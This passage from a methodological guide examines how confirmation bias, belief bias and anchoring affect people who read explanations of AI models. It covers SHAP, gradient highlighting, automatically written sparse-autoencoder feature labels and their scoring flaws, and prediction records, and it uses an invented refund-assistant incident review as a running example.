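Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, studied counsellors during their normal work at six job centres in a European country. From October 2019 to June 2020, the centres used a model that rated each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. Counsellors kept or changed the rating, then scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. In three centres, they also saw the six features that had contributed most to the model's rating, according to SHAP.

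The researchers did not ask the counsellors what they thought causes long-term unemployment. They inferred it from the final ratings, by finding the seven features that best predicted them, such as age and receipt of a social integration subsidy. Then they counted how many of those seven were among SHAP's six. Their regression implies these average confidence ratings:

| | None of the features matched | Four or more matched |
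|---|---|---|
| Counsellor did not see SHAP | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Counsellor saw SHAP | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Seeing SHAP explanations lowered counsellors' confidence by 0.25 when no features matched and raised it by 0.03 when at least four did. Wan and colleagues report the difference, 0.28, as the effect. Most of it comes from unfamiliar explanations making counsellors less sure. The effect falls to 0.08 when the comparison group also includes cases with one matching feature, and to 0.03 when it includes cases with up to two.

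The six centres handled nearly 45,000 registrations during the experiment, which makes these averages precise, but the researchers assigned SHAP to whole centres, with only three in each group. They argue that differences between centres are unlikely to explain an effect that grows with the amount of overlap. The counsellors had also seen the model's rating before giving their own, so the beliefs inferred from their decisions may partly reflect the model.

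Wan and colleagues call the extra confidence unwarranted, but they don't compare it with who stayed unemployed. If the counsellors were good judges of the causes, they had some reason to doubt a prediction based on unfamiliar ones.

### Predicting a model that behaves oddly

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. This argument is valid, but people call it invalid more often than the same argument about cats, which has a believable conclusion.

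González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, looked for this bias in people who use explanations of language models. Their 123 online participants read a question and a passage and predicted which words the model would pick as its answer. A sound model got about 75% of the questions right, while an odd one, trained to pick the first occurrence of the question's last word, got about 15% right. Some participants saw only the text, and others also saw highlighting on the words that mattered most according to either plain gradients or integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

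| Model | Highlighting | Prediction matched the model's answer | Prediction matched the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | None | 16% | 48% |
| Odd | Plain gradients | 69% | 6% |
| Odd | Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Sound | None | 45% | 46% |
| Sound | Plain gradients | 79% | 81% |
| Sound | Integrated gradients | 84% | 88% |

Without highlighting, people mostly failed to predict the odd model's answers. They gave the correct answer three times as often as the model's, even though they saw the model's real answer after every question. It is encouraging that highlighting moved people away from their expectations, but it marked the words that decided where the model's answer began and ended, so they could often read the answer from the highlights. An investigator who wants to know why an assistant approved a refund gets no such help, and nobody tells her the right answer after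 each case.

The best method also depended on the model. It was integrated gradients for the well-behaved model and plain gradients for the odd one. An organisation that tests tools on a well-behaved system could therefore choose the wrong tool for incident reviews.

In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlighting from two models side by side and chose the better model. Against the odd model, they chose correctly 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. Against a model that was only moderately worse, they chose correctly 85% and 52% of the time, respectively, the latter being about what guessing would give. González and colleagues think people had been picking whichever model matched their expectations, and had trouble choosing when both roughly did. This comparison was also harder, which might explain part of the drop.

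### Search, interpretation and memory

The standard account of confirmation bias is a 1998 review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson. According to *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), Nickerson regarded the bias as largely unintentional and found it in how people search for information and interpret ambiguous evidence, and in what they remember.

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes Peter Wason's number puzzle, which shows how the search for evidence goes wrong. Participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule, and try to work it out by proposing other sequences and hearing whether they fit. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" will propose 3, 5, 7 and hear yes. The actual rule is only that the numbers go up. To discover this, she would have to propose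 a sequence that doesn't fit her theory, such as 1, 2, 10, and hear yes again. People tend to propose sequences that fit their theory, a habit psychologists call the positive test strategy.

A team lead who opens the tool only on the 40 forbidden refunds is checking only cases she expects to fit her theory, like a participant in Wason's 2-4-6 task who proposes 3, 5, 7. Her theory predicts that the assistant will be soothing someone in those conversations, and it is. She then reads a vague label as support. A month later she may remember the calming feature clearly and have forgotten the one labelled "dates and deadlines".

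Röthlingshöfer and colleagues take from Nickerson four conditions that strengthen confirmation bias: a firm commitment to the belief, ambiguous evidence, a source that seems credible, and a personal motive for a particular conclusion. An incident review can easily have all four. The lead may have told her manager her theory on the first morning. A feature label is a few words that could mean several things. The tool may come from a well-known laboratory and produce charts that look scientific. The lead may also prefer to find the cause in the model rather than in documents her own team maintains.

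Experts can show confirmation bias too. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which an AI estimate that matched a pathologist's own mistaken estimate reinforced the mistake. Time pressure weakened the effect, which is surprising because González and colleagues cite psychological work in which hurried people relied more on their beliefs.

### A study that found little sign of the bias

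Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, asked 213 people to judge whether eight claims about COVID-19 were true. Most participants judged each claim twice, before and after seeing an explanation written by a language model. Some explanations discussed the claim's wording, and others who had made it and where. Forty-five people saw one explanation of each kind, and the two reached opposite conclusions.

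People who saw these mixed explanations were 60.6% accurate, not significantly better than the 57.7% of those who saw no explanation. Yet people rated the mixed explanations more useful than either kind alone. The researchers suspected that participants were picking out the half that agreed with them. If so, this group should have changed its answers less often than the other groups and become more confident in the answers it kept. It did not change its answers at a significantly different rate, and its confidence rose only slightly, by less than in the group whose two explanations agreed.

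The result counts against the idea that mixed evidence is especially likely to harden opinions. It is weaker evidence about confirmation bias in general, because people in every group mostly kept their first answer, and the comparison could not detect a bias that all the groups shared. With 40 to 45 people in each group, the comparison could also have missed a small difference. In a second study, some participants wrote that mixed explanations had reinforced their first view, while others said the conflict had made them look more closely at both explanations.

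A feature list is usually mixed evidence too, with something in it for most theories.

### When prior knowledge should count

A reader can trust an output more because it fits what she knows without being biased. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had 81 lay people read descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Each person then heard an AI recommendation, which the researchers had written in advance to agree or disagree, and chose again. Confidence rose by 0.96 after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after disagreement. The researchers interpret this asymmetry as a sign of confirmation bias because they would expect an unbiased person to lose about as much confidence after disagreement as she gained after agreement.

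That argument doesn't quite work. Suppose someone gives her own diagnosis 50% and the other two 25% each, and the AI is right 60% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the two wrong options. If it agrees with her, Bayes' theorem gives

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75%

If the AI names one of the other two diagnoses, the probability of her own falls to 33% and that of the AI's rises to 50%. She should switch to the AI's diagnosis. Even without bias, her confidence in whichever diagnosis she favors rises 25 points if the AI agrees with her and stays at 50% if it disagrees.

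Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed. The better evidence of bias comes from those who kept theirs. Someone who starts 70% confident in a diagnosis, with 15% on each alternative, should rise to about 88% after the AI agrees and fall to about 54% after it disagrees, so the loss should be nearly as big as the gain. But participants who kept their diagnosis after disagreement lost only 0.36 points of confidence, compared with an average gain of 0.96 after agreement. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of cases.

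Kliegr and colleagues describe a school of thought, associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, that regards many mental shortcuts as sensible in the settings where people normally use them. Trusting a familiar explanation is a good shortcut when feedback has repeatedly tested a person's beliefs, but a poor one when the explanation is a team lead's recent, untested suspicion.

What the team lead already knows about the assistant should count only once, in her prior odds. A colleague with a different theory should get roughly the same likelihood ratio from the same output.

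### Blind analysis and preregistration

Physicists have the same difficulty when they measure something that others have already measured, since they are tempted to stop looking for mistakes once their result agrees with the accepted value. For example, Robert Millikan's early value for the charge of the electron was slightly too low. According to Richard Feynman, later measurements rose only gradually to the right value because physicists looked harder for errors when their results were far from Millikan's.

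In a blind analysis, researchers hide the answer from themselves until they have settled the method. For the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, people outside the team set the experiment's clock to run at a slightly wrong rate and kept the exact rate secret. The team could still look for faults by comparing batches of data, but nobody could tell how close the result was to any prediction until the team agreed to stop changing the analysis. Feynman's story shows why physicists might want this protection, but it doesn't show how much the protection helps.

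Preregistration protects against the same temptation. Researchers file their hypothesis, methods and planned analysis in a dated registry before they see the results. There is some evidence that this has an effect. Kaplan and Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large US-funded heart trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. In psychology, Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results.

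Neither comparison is an experiment. Ordinary heart treatment also improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit, and psychologists may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas. Still, the differences are so large that registration probably contributed to them.

### Writing the prediction record

An incident review can borrow from both practices with a one-page prediction record. Whoever holds the theory writes it before anyone opens the tool, and it has four parts:

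1. The suspected cause, stated so that it could turn out to be false, with a probability. For example, "The assistant approves forbidden refunds because the customer is upset: 50%."
2. What the output should show if this is right, and how that differs from what it would show if the cause were something else.
3. What would count against it. This has to be something that could really happen.
4. The analysis settings: which conversations, which point in each one, which layer of the model, how many features to list and how strong a feature must be to count as active.

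The record should also list any outputs that someone has already seen, because a prediction made after seeing the output is much less useful. The case manager keeps a dated copy. As with the investigator's notes, the author can add to it but not rewrite it.

The fourth part is the dullest, so people may be tempted to skip it, but every setting left open gives the theory another chance to look right, just as a long feature list does. Suppose the team lead can choose among three layers and four points in the conversation. If each of the 12 combinations has an independent 10% chance of seeming to support a false theory, the probability that at least one will is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Results from real combinations are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above the 10% she gets by choosing one in advance. She can choose sensible settings by practising on ordinary conversations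 from before the incident, much as the physicists tune their analysis while the answer is hidden.

### The refund prediction

Without a record of her expectations, the team lead opens the tool on the 40 forbidden refunds and finds "calming an upset person" active in 36 of them. This looks like excellent support, and in the invented numbers used earlier it raised her confidence from 50% to 90%.

In the second part of the record, she predicts what the feature would do in other conversations. Her theory is that a customer's distress makes the difference between a refusal and an approval. The calming feature should therefore be active more often in the forbidden approvals than in conversations where the assistant properly refused someone equally upset, and she predicts a gap of at least 20 percentage points. She thinks there is a 10% chance of such a gap if her theory is wrong and an 80% chance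 if it is right, but no higher because the tool might miss the relevant feature. A smaller gap will count against her theory.

The case manager picks 40 proper refusals. A colleague who doesn't know how any of the conversations ended has rated how upset the customers were, so that the two sets are comparable. The feature turns out to be active in 36 of the 40 approvals and 35 of the 40 refusals, a gap of 2.5 points. The likelihood ratio for missing the predicted gap is

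(1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 0.2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.22

Her belief should fall from 50% to about 18%. The 36 active features that seemed to confirm her theory now count against it, because she had specified beforehand what to compare them with. If the gap had appeared, the ratio would have been 8 and her belief would have risen to about 89%. She would still have needed an experiment on the model to show that the feature caused the approvals.

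She may see the problem before she runs the tool. When she tries to write down how the output would differ if the outdated document were to blame, she will probably realise that the assistant would be soothing upset customers in that case too.

### The risk of committing too early

Writing a theory down is a form of commitment, which is one of Nickerson's four conditions. Gong and colleagues suspected that their participants stuck to their first answers partly because they had to give one before seeing the explanations. Their second study dropped that step, but it also changed the recruitment site and how the explanations were presented, so the suspicion remains untested. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' participants had also committed to an answer on screen, but they still switched in nearly half of the cases where the AI disagreed, though they had nothing at stake.

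The risk should be lower if the author records a probability, which is easier to revise than a verdict. Writing down what would change her mind should also help, because she can then change it without much embarrassment. She should give the record to the case manager privately, because at a meeting she would have to defend it.

None of these studies tested a prediction record in an incident review. In medicine and psychology, other people can compare a published result with the registered plan, and a record that nobody reads again may have very little effect. The case manager should therefore compare the record with the draft finding and list every difference, including any failed prediction that the report omits.

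## Reading automatically written labels for neurons and features

The team lead's prediction record depends on a feature that a language model named "calming an upset person" after reading a handful of texts. Investigators rely on such labels because a sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many to study one by one. But a label can be wrong or too broad even when it has a high score, and an investigator who reads the label before examining the feature may find it harder to notice the problem.

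### How a label is made and scored

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced automatic labelling in 2023 for single neurons, and other researchers then applied it to sparse autoencoder features. Korznikov and colleagues followed a common version of the method for 200 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder they tested:

1. They ran a large body of text through the language model and collected up to 15 passages on which the feature was most active.
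2. They gave these passages to GPT-4o-mini and asked for a short description of what the feature responds to.
3. They put together 100 test passages. The feature was active on 50 of them, at varying strengths, and inactive on the other 50, which they picked at random.
4. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini read the description and predicted, for each test passage, whether the feature would be active.
5. The score was the proportion of correct predictions. Guessing would give 0.5.

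Researchers call this kind of scoring "detection". Two other kinds are common. In fuzzing, the scoring model sees passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature will activate on every token (a word or piece of a word), and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

All three methods measure how well a description predicts when a feature is active. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a description based on activating text does not specify what would change in the model if the feature were suppressed. Even if the description "calming an upset person" scored perfectly, we would not know whether the feature had anything to do with approving refunds.

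### Tools that write prose from activations

A label describes one feature across many texts. Two newer tools instead describe a model's activations at one point in one text, in sentences or whole paragraphs.

The first is the natural-language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to investigate why Claude sometimes answered in the wrong language. One network describes the activations in words, and a second rebuilds the activations from that description. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction will be poor, so training pushes the first network to include it.

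However, false text can still help the second network rebuild the activations. Suppose angry customers in the training data are nearly always angry about late parcels. The first network could then mention a late parcel whenever a customer is angry, even when there was no late parcel. The second network would still rebuild the activations quite well, but the explanation would mislead an investigator. This may be one reason why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the explanations more reliable on general themes than on details.

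The second tool is the activation oracle, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues described in 2025. It is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in plain English. The training uses questions with known answers, such as what instructions the other model had received.

Because an investigator can ask an oracle anything, she can easily ask a leading question. "Is the assistant trying to calm the customer?" already contains the team lead's theory, and the oracle might give a fluent yes even if the activations hold no information on the subject. She should start with an open question, such as "What is the assistant about to do?" She should also ask the leading question about ordinary conversations to see how often the oracle answers yes.

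### What the strongest examples leave out

The model that writes a label usually sees only the passages where the feature was most active. Suppose a feature is active on 5 million tokens, 1% of a 500-million-token collection, and the model sees passages for only the top 15. Those 15 may share a property that most of the others lack.

A 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited in Chen's *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), found that explanations also depend on the data used to find the top activations. If a tool collects its examples from web pages, its labels describe what features do on web pages, but the refund assistant mostly reads customer messages.

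Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, used each label to generate new text that should activate the feature, then measured whether it did. This is a harder test than predicting activity on existing passages. The labels came from the method used by Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature, and covered ten features in each of four layers of three language models. The new text activated the feature at rates between 0.09 and 0.75, depending on the model and layer, and the rate was below 0.5 in ten of the 12 layers. The same labels scored between 0.52 and 0.70 at predicting activity on existing text.

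One feature had a label about English negative contractions using "n't". When Han and colleagues tested it, the feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't" but responded to "can't". Another had a label about thread locks, which stop parts of a program from interfering with each other. They confirmed that label and found that the feature ignored ordinary sentences about locks on doors. Their own system, which drafts several descriptions, tests them on new sentences and revises them, scored between 0.23 and 0.97 on the new-text test. They were comparing their own method with a rival, and ten features per layer is a small sample, so the exact gap between the methods may not hold, though the "can't" example doesn't depend on the sample size.

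The same problem could easily affect the refund team's label. Suppose the feature responds to polite customer-service replies in general, and most strongly to apologies. The 50 active test passages are all service replies, and in 40 of them somebody is upset. The 50 inactive ones are random web text, and one contains an upset person. Using the label "calming an upset person", the scoring model classifies 40 of the active passages and 49 of the inactive ones correctly, for a score of 0.89.

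Now suppose the test passages were 50 replies to upset customers and 50 polite replies to contented ones, and the feature was active on 48 of the first group and 45 of the second. The label would be right about 48 passages in the first group but only 5 in the second, so its score would fall to 0.53. The refund team needs this second test because every conversation in its files is with a customer and nearly every reply is polite.

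### One label for many features

Even an accurate label may fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed a public collection of 722 features from two small language models. Experts had labelled them by hand with 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features in 18 layers. In their notes, the experts described some of these features as specific to algebra or scientific writing, but a reader who sees only the label would miss that.

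McCann also measured how much a label narrows down the choice of feature, in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, and the remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical feature list. Thirteen of the 15 most common labels in the collection concern singular and plural words, so the experts were labelling features that were already similar. McCann expects duplicates to be at least as common among automatic labels, but did not measure this. The Neuronpedia labels that Han and colleagues quote are longer than the experts' labels, which averaged three words, so exact duplicates may be rarer. But near-duplicates would mislead a reader just as much.

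The usual scores can't detect a collision. "Plural nouns" may score very well because it correctly predicts when one feature is active, even though it would do the same for many of the other 100. McCann proposes a discrimination score to fix this. For two similar features, the scoring model is given the first feature's description, a passage that activates only the first feature, and a passage that activates only the second. The score is how often the model rates the first passage as the better fit, so a label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. McCann did not run this test on real labels.

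In the refund case, one feature might respond to angry customers and another to the assistant's apologies, yet both might be labeled "calming an upset person". If one investigator finds the first feature in the approvals and another finds the second in a change to the system prompt, their notes will appear to agree. Investigators should therefore identify features by number and layer in their notes, and search the whole list for similar labels before writing that "the calming feature" did something.

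### Scoring data that gives away the answer

A scoring test is supposed to show that the description helps predict the feature, but Chen found that a simple rule could get most of the answers right without the description. Chen used stored fuzzing results from Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Neuronpedia had cut each active passage to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so that point was the middle token in 91.3% of cases. The middle token was almost always marked in active passages and almost never marked in inactive ones.

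Chen's rule was to answer yes whenever the middle token was marked. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models given the descriptions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the proportion of active passages accepted and the proportion of inactive ones rejected, so guessing gives 0.5. A rule based only on the number of marks reached 0.969.

Neuronpedia hadn't stored which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. If the marks on the inactive passages had been in random positions instead, the middle-token rule would have scored 0.880 and beaten the language models in only about half of the runs. The rule that counts marks does not depend on their positions.

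Chen found other leaks. In one widely used scoring program, ten of the 50 test passages for every feature had also been shown to the model that wrote the description. In OpenAI's simulation data for neurons, the five most active passages come first in the file. A rule that predicted activity only on those five had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions.

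None of this shows that the language models used the leaks. GPT-4 never saw the order of the file, and in the few fuzzing items where the middle-token cue pointed to the wrong answer, the language models mostly gave the right one. Chen also compared one scoring model's results for 49 features on the stored passages and on passages cut at random points from ordinary web text. Scores were higher on the stored passages, but the two sets of scores ranked the features similarly (rank correlation 0.73). So the leaks make a score of 0.84 hard to interpret, but they haven't been shown to make bad labels score higher than good ones.

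The passages cut at random points also gave the best evidence that descriptions contain information about the features. The scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the feature's activity when it used the real descriptions, and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among features. Investigators can ask a tool's supplier for the same comparison. If shuffled labels score nearly as well as the real ones, investigators can learn very little about the labels from the score.

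### Labels from random networks

High scores can also come from networks that have learned nothing. Heap and colleagues randomised language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and scored 100 features per autoencoder by fuzzing. The random copies of the smallest models scored relatively poorly, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and for the largest one the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. An earlier study of single-layer models found that the scores did separate trained from random models, so model size seems to matter.

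The test can produce bad scores, since scores fell to about the level of guessing when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of each word. They suggest two reasons why random copies of the model might score well on real text, and leave open which matters more. Patterns already in the text, such as words that appear only rarely, may survive passing through a random network, or the network may strengthen or even introduce such patterns. They claim only that the average score can't show whether features from trained models are meaningful, not that those features are meaningless.

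Korznikov and colleagues got a similar result with partly random autoencoders. One version, whose feature directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normal training. The labels sounded just as sensible, including "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals" and one about "future events and deadlines". A refund investigator could find support for two rival theories in these features, even though the autoencoder had barely learned its feature directions.

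These labels may accurately describe when the features were active, because the underlying language model was real. But they don't show that the model uses kindness as a unit in its own computation, which an investigator will tend to assume when she sees a named feature.

Repeatability alone is not a good reason to trust a score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard labelling test five times on one autoencoder and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. Chanin used artificial data with known features to test whether other measures of autoencoder quality track the truth, but couldn't test the labelling score this way because the artificial features have no meaning in words. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the labelling score tracks the truth. Chen cites earlier studies that checked explanations in other ways, for instance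 on functions whose correct descriptions were known.

### Anchoring

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in 1974. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it showed. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

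A later measure of anchoring divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel this gives

(45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36

A value of 0 would mean that the wheel had no influence, and 1 would mean that the estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

Unlike the wheel, a feature label usually contains relevant information. A reader is right to shift her interpretation towards a label that is usually accurate, and she is anchored only if her interpretation stays closer to the label than the examples justify.

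The best-known experiment on anchoring in explainable AI, by Nourani and colleagues (2021), used a system that recognised activities in cooking videos. The researchers varied whether participants saw its strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated what it could do. Participants in this study formed a first impression of how good the system was, whereas a feature label could create a first impression of what the evidence means.

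No published experiment appears to have given people right, wrong and missing labels for the same features and compared their conclusions. The closest study is Eidt and Feldhus (2026), *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*. They had 18 computer science students use a tool that shows the inner workings of a language model, with feature labels and explanations written by another model. The students answered comprehension questions almost perfectly, averaging 0.95 for novices and 1.00 for the most experienced. But everyone had the written explanations, so the study can't show how much they helped, and it didn't measure the effect of wrong ones. The tool's own checks found that 87% to 100% of the claims in its explanations agreed with the underlying data, depending on the type of analysis, so the students were probably shown a few wrong claims.

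The claim that labels anchor their readers is therefore an inference from other kinds of judgment. It seems reasonable, because a label is short, comes first, and sits above examples that could mean several things. However, readers can check the label against those examples, and people who can check an answer for themselves seem to be less easily misled by explanations. Hiding the label for a few minutes takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if the anchoring effect turns out to be small.

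### Reading the examples before the label

The order of release for the refund incident already has the case manager hide the labels when he hands over the feature lists, and this procedure covers what the investigator does with each feature:

1. The case manager hides the label, its score and any written summary.
2. He divides the feature's range of activity, from just above zero to its maximum, into five equal bands and picks ten examples at random from each. He does not crop them around the strongest word.
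3. He adds 20 passages where the feature was inactive, including some that resemble the active ones, and a sample of unrelated text such as news reports or recipes.
4. The investigator writes her own description, including what the feature ignores, and rates her confidence from 1 to 7.
5. She writes three sentences that should activate the feature and three similar ones that shouldn't, runs them, and corrects her description if necessary.
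6. The case manager reveals the label. She records whether it agrees with her description, and if she changes her mind she notes which example persuaded her. Her first description stays in the file.
7. She searches for other features with the same or a similar label.

At ten minutes per feature, checking a list of 50 would take more than eight hours, so the team will have to choose which features to check. It should choose them by their estimated effect on the approval, since choosing by label would mean relying on the labels being checked.

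*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for researchers checking automatic labels that follows this order. Its users first look for the pattern in a feature's examples, then judge whether descriptions written by three different language models match it. The tool also sorts failures into types, which would be useful at step 6. A description may miss a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending, or a shared context, such as a topic or tone. Alternatively, the problem may be the feature itself, because its examples have no common pattern or because it and another feature split one concept arbitrarily. Kim and colleagues tried the tool with three experts on 16,384 features to demonstrate how to find bad labels, but they did not measure anchoring.

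If the investigator's description matches the label, she can be more confident about what activates the feature, but the label is still a hypothesis about what the feature does. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, treat every automatic label as a hypothesis and test it with new examples, with prompts that differ in one respect, and by altering the feature inside the model.

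Explanations from a natural-language autoencoder or an oracle have no activity bands to sample. The investigator can instead read the conversation and write down what she thinks is happening before she sees the tool's explanation. The case manager can then show her explanations of several neighbouring points in the conversation, and she can give more weight to themes that recur than to a detail that appears once.

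### What "calming an upset person" might turn out to mean

Suppose the investigator follows this procedure for the calming feature, using the assistant's own replies. Out of every 1,000 replies in which the feature is active, the numbers (all invented) are:

| Strength, as a share of the maximum | Typical reply | Replies in this band | Someone is upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | "I'm so sorry, I understand how frustrating this is" | 50 | 9 of 10 examples |
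| 60–80% | "I'm sorry about the delay" | 100 | 5 of 10 |
| 40–60% | "Thank you for your patience" | 150 | 3 of 10 |
| 20–40% | "Of course, I'd be happy to help" | 300 | 1 of 10 |
| 0–20% | "You're welcome" | 400 | 0 of 10 |

The model that wrote the label would have seen examples only from the top band, where "calming an upset person" is a good description. Over the whole range, the number of replies that involve an upset person is about

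50 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.5 + 150 × 0.3 + 300 × 0.1 + 400 × 0 = 170

That is 17% of the replies in which the feature is active. The investigator, who hasn't seen the label, would probably describe the feature as something like "polite service phrases, strongest in apologies". This would explain why the team lead found the feature about equally often in the forbidden approvals and the proper refusals, since the assistant is polite to nearly everyone.

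The label might still be useful when the feature is strongly active. If the feature exceeded 80% of its maximum much more often in the forbidden approvals than in the refusals, the team lead's theory would regain some support. But she would have to record that threshold in her predictions before looking, because otherwise she could try thresholds until one supported her theory.

### An experiment to measure the anchor

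Researchers could measure how labels affect readers with a fairly small experiment. They would need about 30 features whose meaning they had already established by thorough testing, and a group of people who can read feature pages. Each reader would see ten features with the correct label, ten with a label shuffled in from another feature, and ten with no label. Each feature would come with the same examples in all three conditions, and the researchers would rotate the conditions so that every feature appeared equally often under each one.

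After studying a feature, the reader would predict whether it is active on some new passages. The most informative passages are lures, which fit the shuffled label although the feature is inactive on them. Readers in all three conditions would see the same lures. The strength of the anchor would be

anchor = P(reader says "active" on a lure | shuffled label) − P(reader says "active" on a lure | no label)

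If readers accepted 10% of lures without a label and 30% with the shuffled label, the anchoring effect would be 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller effect, from 10% to 20%, the study would need about 200 independent answers per condition. Twenty readers could give 200 answers if each judged ten features per condition, with one lure per feature. But answers from the same person tend to be similar, so 40 readers would be safer.

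With shuffled labels, the study would probably underestimate the harm that realistic errors do, because a reader who sees a page of apologies labeled "chemical formulas" is likely to ignore the label. A fourth condition should therefore use nearly right labels, such as "calming an upset person" for a feature that responds to polite replies. A fifth should reveal the correct or nearly right label only after the reader has written a description, to test the reading procedure.

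The results could favour showing labels first. Suppose a correct label improved readers' accuracy by 10 points compared with no label, and a wrong one reduced it by 20. If w is the proportion of wrong labels, showing labels would help on average when 10 × (1 − w) > 20 × w, or when fewer than a third of the labels are wrong. Revealing the label later would be better only if readers kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss.

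## Requiring rival explanations and slower judgment

Hiding a feature's label until the investigator has written her own description is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Doctors already use such steps when they work through checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to rule out an alternative first. Incident reviews need them because people may look less carefully at the records once they receive an explanation, and they rarely look for a second cause when they already have one in mind.

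### Explanations that take the place of checking

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave 16 hospital staff (12 ward managers or assistant ward managers and four registered nurses) a tool that suggested changes to a ward's shift plan. Each person accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", while eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

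| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of looking time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decisions, from 1 to 7 (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

The researchers infer that the explanations replaced some of the checking and mainly reassured people. The average viewing times fit this interpretation. People looked at the screen for about 163 seconds without explanations and 162 with them, but with explanations they spent 20 seconds less on the plan, 14 more on the suggestions and 5 more on a list of broken scheduling rules.

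The evidence is thin, though. Times varied widely between people, and the changes in seconds, unlike the changes in shares, were not reliable. Explanations add text, so people would look longer at that part of the screen just to read it. Three participants never noticed the explanations. The researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted but didn't measure whether the suggestions were any good, so the study can't show that less time on the plan led to worse decisions.

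Warren and colleagues' participants also opened fewer source documents when they had a real explanation. Similarly, a team lead in the refund review might read a fluent paragraph about the assistant's activations and then skim the retrieval log.

### Three ways to slow people down

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of forcing functions with AI. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, such as how much each would reduce the meal's carbohydrates. It identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time, and otherwise overlooked it and suggested replacing the ingredient with the next most carbohydrates.

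Two of the designs showed the suggestion and its explanation straight away, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three added a forcing step:

- People decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The analysis covers 199 people recruited online, after the researchers excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each person used two designs, and some had no AI at all for one of their two rounds. These are the results for finding the right ingredient to remove:

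| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

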